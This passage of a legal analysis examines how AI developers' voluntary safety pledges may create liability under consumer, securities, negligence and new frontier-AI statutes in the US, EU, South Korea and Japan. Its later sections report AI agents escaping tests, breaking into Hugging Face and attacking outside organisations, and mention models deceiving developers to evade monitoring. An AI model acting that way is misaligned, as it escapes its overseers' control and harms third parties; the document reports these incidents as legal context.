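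Materiality is the main problem with the Seoul claim. The FTC could rely on its presumption that safety claims are material, but the developer would reply that people choose a chatbot for its price and the quality of its answers. A survey might settle the point. If a third of subscribers said they would have chosen a competitor had the developer made no safety pledge, the developer's reply would be hard to believe.

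The Hiroshima answer is plainly false, but hardly any consumers read reports on the OECD's website. The developer could argue that it wrote the report for governments and researchers and that it had no connection with selling subscriptions. The case against the developer would be much stronger if it copied the answer onto its subscription page. A European authority would then do better to use Article 6(1), because the problem is a false statement of fact rather than a breach of the code.

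Small changes to the example would defeat the Seoul claim under Article 6(2)(b). If the British government's press release had been the only statement that the developer joined the commitments, the developer itself would not have told consumers that a code bound it. Claims based on most of the other commitments would also fail, because those commitments leave so much for the company to decide that they are not firm.

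The EU directive protects only consumers. An employer that buys hiring software because of a false safety claim would have to use contract law or national rules on advertising to businesses.

### *Kasky v. Nike*

Companies make many of their safety claims outside advertisements, for example in replies to critics. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the leading American case on whether consumer law covers such statements. In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike of tolerating abuse and low pay in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike answered in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It said that its policies protected workers from physical abuse and that the workers were paid at least what local law required.

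Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's laws on unfair competition and false advertising, alleging that these statements were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment fully protected the statements because they were part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It classed the statements as commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely customers. The state can punish commercial speech that is false or misleading, but the court did not decide whether Nike's claims were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it without a ruling. The parties settled in 2003, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories.

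The reasoning fits some AI pledges well. If a developer answers a critical open letter by announcing that outside experts tested its latest model, it is making a factual claim about its own operations, and some of the readers are probably customers. The First Amendment would give much stronger protection to a developer's argument that governments should regulate AI lightly, because that argument is part of a political debate.

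Kasky did not claim that Nike's statements had cost him anything. At the time, California let any person sue on behalf of the general public. In November 2004, the state's voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private claimants to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people could meet this requirement if they had bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label and would not have bought them otherwise.

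If the developer in the earlier example had advertised the medical testing, a subscriber who paid $20 because of the advertisement could therefore sue in California. A researcher who discovered that the model was untested but never subscribed normally could not. The state's attorney general and certain local prosecutors can sue without showing that they lost anything, so a critic without standing might do best to take the evidence to one of them.

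### Vagueness, opinion and reliance

A company usually argues first that its statement was too vague for anyone to rely on. American lawyers call such statements puffery. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a conservative media organisation sued over restrictions on its YouTube videos. It argued that YouTube had advertised falsely by declaring that everyone deserves to have a voice. The federal appeals court rejected the claim because such statements cannot be proved true or false. A court would probably treat a pledge to develop AI "responsibly" the same way.

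Florida may have this difficulty in its lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by calling safety a core part of its mission and falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The first statement is close to puffery. The second is easier to test, because the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week instead of the months it needed, but the parties could still dispute what counts as "adequate". The state's list of deceptive statements does not include the Seoul commitments or the Hiroshima code.

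The same complaint describes a much more precise promise. According to the state, OpenAI announced that a team working on the control of very advanced AI would receive 20% of its computing power, but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A court could check that with company records. OpenAI might reply that its 2023 announcement spread the 20% over four years, although it disbanded the team after less than a year. Even if the state proved that OpenAI broke the promise, the company could argue that it was not material to consumers, since hardly anyone subscribed to ChatGPT because of it.

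Florida seeks damages, court orders and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In September a federal judge sent the case back to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Claims about what a subscription includes have fared better so far. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed a proposed class action over how much usage Anthropic advertised for its top-tier Claude subscriptions, but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The judge did not find that Anthropic had misled anyone. Unlike most safety pledges, advertised usage is both something customers can measure and something they pay more to get.

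A company can also defend a statement as an opinion. The Supreme Court set the limits of this defence in *Omnicare* (2015), a case brought by investors. An opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it, if it includes a false fact, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect to know. A developer that writes "We believe our model is safe for children" could not rely on this defence if its own testers had reported the opposite and it had done nothing in response.

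Whether lack of reliance is a defence depends on who is suing. The FTC need not show that anyone relied on the statement, and a European authority need only consider how the average consumer would probably react. But a private claimant in California who alleges deception must show that they personally relied on the statement. The developer's lawyers will ask whether the subscriber had read the safety page before paying, and most subscribers will have to say they had not.

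### Statements to investors

Investors often have more company statements to sue over, because American law requires companies to publish detailed information, mainly in a registration statement, before they sell shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement about a material fact or omitted a fact needed to avoid misleading them. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or, usually, that they read the document.

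Investors who sue over statements made elsewhere, such as in an interview or a safety framework, normally use Rule 10b-5. This is harder because they must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused them a loss. They do not always have to show that they read the statement, because the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that judges may presume that investors in an efficient market rely on public statements through the share price.

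A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, given everything else publicly known. A developer's failure to test the model that earns most of its revenue would probably be material, especially if a government might block the model's release, but a failure to test a minor translation tool probably would not.

Two cases suggest how judges would treat a safety pledge in a securities filing. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 workers. Investors sued over the company's claims about its safety record, which included published accident rates. The case settled for $265 million after a federal court let it continue in 2012. Investors also sued Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting the code. In 2017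 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because an ethics code expresses aspirations and does not promise that everyone will comply.

A bare mention in a filing that a developer joined the Seoul commitments looks more like Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, while a statement that an outside laboratory tested every model looks more like Massey's accident rates.

Anthropic's 2026 registration statement shows how one AI company describes safety to investors. It has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Companies routinely publish long lists of risks before selling shares, and such a list is not a sign of wrongdoing. It mainly protects the company, because investors cannot easily claim that the company hid a danger it described to them.

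Warnings protect a company only if they are accurate. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court let investors sue over filings that warned of possible privacy failures but did not disclose a flaw Google had already found in its social network, Google+. By the same reasoning, a chatbot maker could mislead investors by warning that it might lose its safety testers when they had all resigned.

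US law protects many company forecasts from investor lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but it does not protect forecasts made in a company's first public share offering. A developer should therefore take particular care in wording any promise about future testing in its first registration statement.

### Negligence and reasonable care

People harmed by an AI system may never have bought it, read about it or invested in the company. They would most likely sue for negligence, which does not require a purchase. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their injury.

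A pledge is most useful on the question of reasonable care. Besides showing what the developer knew, it can show that the industry considered a precaution practical. If twenty companies have promised to test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, a developer that ran no such tests would struggle to argue that they were too difficult or expensive.

But a promise is weaker evidence than a common practice. A developer without a safety framework could point out that several other Seoul signatories had missed the deadline too.

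Even a universal practice does not settle what reasonable care requires. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. They had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the two tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that kept every Seoul commitment could still lose a negligence case if a cheap and obvious safeguard would have prevented the harm.

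English courts can give more weight to an accepted standard, at least when it comes from the government. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), textile workers had lost some hearing after years near noisy machines. The UK Supreme Court held that an ordinary employer could reasonably follow the official code on noise until the dangers of lower noise levels became better known. It expected earlier action from employers that knew more than the rest of the industry. The largest AI developers probably know more about their models' dangers than anyone else, so they might gain little from this defence. The Seoul text also supports the defence less than an official code would, because the companies wrote it for themselves.

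Breaking a pledge is not automatically negligent either. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell on a woman and injured her. The opera house's policy was for ushers to use flashlights to guide people, but no usher had helped him. New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A developer that broke a promise to pause all training after any serious incident could argue that the promise demanded more than reasonable care, since a careful company might respond less drastically.

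Claimants sometimes argue that a voluntary promise itself creates a duty of care. In its negligence claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI's duties were "assumed voluntarily" as a condition of selling ChatGPT in the state. American courts recognise that someone who undertakes to protect others must do so carefully, but they usually impose liability only if that person made the danger worse or others relied on the protection. The Wal-Mart workers lost a similar argument because the company had never undertaken to protect them.

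### The San Francisco lawsuit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofit groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop the development of more powerful models, using AI companies' statements to support their case. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the statutes Kasky used. Kasky argued that Nike's statements were false, whereas Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes executives' warnings about catastrophic risks and adds that "Defendants are not wrong". It cites the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". According to the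 groups, Anthropic also warned investors in its registration statement that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices. The 63-page complaint rests on the first two, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, so the groups do not have to prove that the companies deceived anyone. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

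- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to the public's use of property (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The executives' warnings could help prove what AI companies knew about the dangers of AI. But most of the warnings concern future disasters, so the groups' allegations about recent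 incidents, such as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, may better show that harm has already begun.

The groups want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would prohibit the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had when the groups sued. The other would prohibit AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

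Under Proposition 64, these groups must show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the dangers, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that a doctors' association could sue a health insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy, as long as that time was separate from work on the lawsuit. The four groups therefore have a reasonable argument that they can sue, if they can document what they spent.

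The orders the groups want will be much harder to obtain. A judge may well decide that only a legislature should halt the development of a whole technology. The first order would also be difficult to apply, because somebody would have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" when it might be better at programming but worse at medical questions. Hetzscholdt similarly finds the groups' evidence of safety problems substantial but their case for an injunction considerably more difficult.

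Claims Journal reported that Meta declined to comment and that the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response in court, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

The lawsuit does not appear to rely on an international pledge. The groups open their complaint with executives' warnings and recent incidents, and news reports do not mention the Seoul commitments or the Hiroshima code as part of the case. The groups could still use the Seoul text as evidence. In the fourth commitment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise would make it harder for them to argue that stopping development is an unthinkable precaution, although it would not prove that any model had crossed a threshold.

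### Whether liability discourages pledges

Companies can reasonably object that these lawsuits punish them for speaking. A developer that publishes a detailed safety promise gives claimants much more to quote than a competitor that promises nothing. The November lawsuit adds to this worry because the groups are using the companies' own honest warnings against them. A frank description of risks can protect a company against claims by its investors but also help other claimants show that it knew about the danger.

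Nike's behavior offers some evidence for the objection. After the California Supreme Court ruled against it, Nike decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. It resumed public reporting in 2005, after the case had settled and Proposition 64 had narrowed who could sue. The threat of litigation apparently stopped the reporting for a while, though other pressures may have led Nike to resume it.

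Antitrust law creates a different risk, because a company can be sued for making a joint pledge even if it keeps the pledge. On 18 September 2026, paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google. The users allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made the users' subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). As evidence, they cite what they describe as coordinated responses by the companies on 12 September. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the users object to the companies "publicly agreeing" to "pace the frontier".

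If this theory succeeded, companies that promised one another to pause could face an antitrust lawsuit for agreeing and another lawsuit for failing to pause. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more freedom to work together on safety than the antitrust debate suggests, and he points to several existing legal routes with different degrees of protection. A company can also reduce the antitrust risk by setting its safety policy without consulting its competitors.

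Lawsuits have not stopped companies from making pledges. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House safety accord on 29 September, eleven days after the antitrust lawsuit and almost four months after Florida sued OpenAI. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, so signing added little risk for the companies. Lawsuits may affect the wording of pledges more than their number, since a company can protect itself by replacing "we test every model" with "we aim to test our models".

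Such a change helps customers if the company tests only most of its models, because the weaker sentence is then the accurate one. Customers lose more when a company tests every model but no longer dares to say so. Courts can limit that loss by following the approach in *Gilson* and not treating a company as negligent merely because it fell short of an unusually ambitious promise. They have less reason to protect a company that falsely described tests it had already carried out, because it could have avoided liability by checking its records.

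## Laws that turn voluntary pledges into duties

A developer can protect itself against many of these lawsuits by promising less, but that does not protect it from a statute that requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. California, New York and Illinois have passed such statutes, and the EU's AI Act has a similar effect. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2023 White House commitments stated that companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

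### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. It took effect in January 2026.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as an autonomous cyberattack or expert help with a biological weapon. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would fall outside the definition, however much total harm it caused. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards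 and outside assessment, but the developer sets its own thresholds.

SB 53's main change from the Seoul commitments is that a large developer must "comply with" its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each new frontier model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, then skips the test to release a model before a competitor. Under SB 53, California's attorney general only has to show that the framework required the test and the developer did not arrange it, whereas an authority using consumer law would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

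If the developer then announces that it followed its framework, it commits a second violation, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, but that exemption does not excuse the missing test.

A developer could instead weaken its framework before the release. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could apparently drop the test, release the model the next day and announce the change weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the published version binds the developer until it publishes a new one, but the text is unclear. The developer would still find it hard to hide the missing test, because by the time it releases the model it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.

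Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. For example, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Medicare portal breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report a similar breach in California.

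The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. The number of violations could therefore matter more than the maximum, but the law does not define how violations are counted. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no penalty.

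### An early complaint about OpenAI

In February 2026, The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it had complied. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

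The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the complaint had any effect. The two sides disagreed about what a document written by OpenAI meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it, but they are more cautious when the state seeks a penalty. A vague framework may therefore protect a developer under SB 53, much as a vague pledge does under consumer law.

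### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The original act would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such ban.

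Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
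| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can seek these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

New York requires slightly more in the framework itself, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A new office in New York's financial services department will administer the act and may add reporting and publication requirements. It could, for example, require developers to name their outside testers, as the British parliamentarians had asked Google to do for Gemini.

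The Illinois audit is the largest addition. Each year an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

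In the earlier example, an auditor with access to internal records could discover that the cyberattack test was missing, which an outsider probably could not. But the auditor judges the developer largely against its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act sets its own duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological incidents, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights among the harms involved.

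Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties go further than the American laws, because a provider cannot comply merely by following a weak policy it wrote itself.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out ways to meet these duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. All seven companies had joined the Seoul commitments.

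Signing the Code is voluntary but has legal consequences. Until the EU publishes harmonised technical standards, a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, although signing is not conclusive proof. A provider that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies. Meta, which did not sign, therefore has the same duties as OpenAI, which did, but must explain more about how it meets them. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

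Breaking the Code is not itself an offence under the AI Act. Suppose a signatory's model carries out a serious cyberattack and the signatory reports it after three weeks, but the Code allows only five days. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the signatory broke Article 55, which requires reports "without undue delay". The Code would be good evidence of how quickly the signatory thought it could report.

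These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and have them restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer that earns $20 billion a year, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

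### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon use these powers against two developers whose AI agents escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

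Both companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, found the documents insufficient and sent its formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that experts have not settled how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around placing things on the market. This defence is strongest for models that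 a company never released. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this view because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Andrš argues that even models kept inside a company may fall under the Act. A recital excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

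Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this exception is of limited use to the Commission because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to attack other organisations.

The Commission would have the best case if the company had already released the model or was preparing to, because the escape might show that the company had assessed the model's risks badly. Some researchers already think the Act reaches too far. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models and code with their papers may face liability despite the Act's promise not to interfere with science. That concern matters less for Article 55, since hardly any university trains a model above the computing threshold.

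Another obstacle is that the Hugging Face breach happened before the Commission could impose fines, and EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission may therefore have to base any fine on failures that continued after 2 August or on incomplete replies to its October requests, which the Act penalises separately.

A missing incident report may be easier to prove than a bad risk assessment. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, which the EU AI Act required it to report. But Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Herbosch and Bastians warn that the Act may not cover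 future incidents.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit and Japan led the Hiroshima process, but their AI laws have much weaker sanctions than the EU's. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety rules cover systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet certain other criteria. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry, but they do not have to publish a safety framework. Separate rules cover generative AI and "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending.

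If a developer breaks the safety rules, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the violation. The ministry can fine the developer only if it disobeys the order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives the ministry someone to send orders to.

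Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, asks companies to make an effort to use AI appropriately and to cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. A company that ignored the Hiroshima code might therefore receive advice, but the act would not fine or otherwise penalise it.

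### What became of each Seoul commitment

The table compares the Seoul commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, with the three American state laws and the EU rules.

| Seoul commitment | State laws | EU AI Act and Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction: publish a framework | Duty for large developers | Code signatories send one to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Became a duty |
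| I. Assess risks | Developers must describe and follow their own approach | Direct duty | Became a duty |
| II. Set thresholds | Required, but without reasons or examples | Code requires criteria for acceptable risk | Became a duty, weakened in the states |
| III. Explain safeguards | Required | Developers must also reduce the risks | Became a duty, stronger in the EU |
| IV. Stop if risks are too high | Binding only if the framework says so | Code signatories should not proceed; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Weakened |
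| V. Invest in better methods | No equivalent | No equivalent | In none |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Framework must describe internal governance | Code covers both | Partly a duty |
| VII. Be transparent | Public report with each new frontier model | Most details go to the AI Office | Became a duty |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Report must cover outside evaluators | Code generally requires outside evaluation | Became a duty, but narrower |

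South Korea's act also turns the first commitment and part of the third into duties, while Japan's makes none of them binding.

The fourth commitment lost the most. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024, and New York removed its similar ban. Under the remaining laws, a promise to stop becomes enforceable if a developer puts it in its framework, which gives the developer a reason to leave it out. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Whatever its reasons, this reduced what California's attorney general could enforce.

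The state laws turn the eighth commitment into a narrower but more precise duty. The commitment covers civil society and the public, whereas the laws require information only about outside evaluators. But a large developer must now publish that information by the time it releases a new frontier model. If SB 53 had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could not have waited months to say whether outsiders had tested it.

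The companies also affirmed several general practices at Seoul. The EU and South Korea now require labels on some AI-generated content. None of the laws requires companies to help solve the world's greatest challenges, and it is hard to see how a court could enforce such a duty.

### References to international pledges and standards

None of these laws appears to name the Seoul commitments or the Hiroshima code. The California legislature comes close in SB 53, finding that major developers have "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. New York's legislature made almost the same finding. Both legislatures clearly meant to turn a voluntary practice into a duty, but they were not necessarily relying on the Seoul text, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks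 before the summit.

All three state laws also require a framework to explain how the developer incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". An attorney general could cite the Seoul commitments as evidence of such practices, but a developer could probably comply by explaining that it had considered them and adopted only a few.

Elsewhere, references to international texts mainly guide officials. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps draw up codes of practice. Japan's act directs the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, which could include the Hiroshima code, but the guidelines do not bind companies.

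A legislature can create a much stronger link. Unlike SB 315, another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as complying with one of the bill's requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act.

### What civil society groups can do

A campaign group cannot sue for the penalties in any of the three state laws. It can report a critical safety incident, but officials in each state "may" review reports from the public and must review those from developers. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and California will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

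California may leave room for some private lawsuits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out a private right to sue, while SB 53 contains no comparable statement. Plaintiffs could use California's Unfair Competition Law, which also covers breaches of other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim over bank disclosures, although Congress had removed the private right to sue under the federal statute involved.

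A subscriber who paid for a model because the developer falsely claimed to have followed its framework could try the same argument. The subscriber could seek a refund or an injunction, but not the $1 million penalty. The developer would argue that the legislature reserved enforcement for the attorney general. The subscriber has a fairly good reply, because SB 53 reserves only the penalties and states that it does not limit remedies under existing law. A watchdog group that had lost nothing would lack standing.

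Employees may be more useful to an investigation than outsiders. California and Illinois protect staff who handle critical safety risks when they report violations to the attorney general, and California expressly lets them sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. An employee who knew about the skipped cyberattack test could report it, and a campaign group could help that employee find a lawyer.

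In the EU, the formal right to complain to the AI Office about a general-purpose model belongs to businesses that build AI systems on it. A civil society group could send evidence informally or help one of those businesses complain.

Groups can also influence the rules themselves. An analysis by the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sources, or sponsors, of SB 53. New York can add reporting requirements, which gives such groups another opportunity to shape the rules.

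### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

Congress could override the state laws but has not yet passed a general statute that does so. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force needs a legal argument that judges will accept.

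Opponents could argue that state rules burden interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

A free speech challenge looks more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to express opinions about catastrophic risk. California could answer that a framework describes safety measures for a product. That seems the better view, at least for facts such as test results. The ban on false statements should be easier to defend, because the First Amendment does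 not protect misleading commercial speech.

States could also let federal standards replace part of their laws. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to those in SB 53. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but failing to meet it would violate SB 53. Nonbinding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California. The White House's Joint Commitment probably would not qualify unless a federal agency turned it into guidance with suitable reporting rules. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also required independent audits.

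SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract required a developer to keep a model's test results secret, the developer might not have to include them in its public report.
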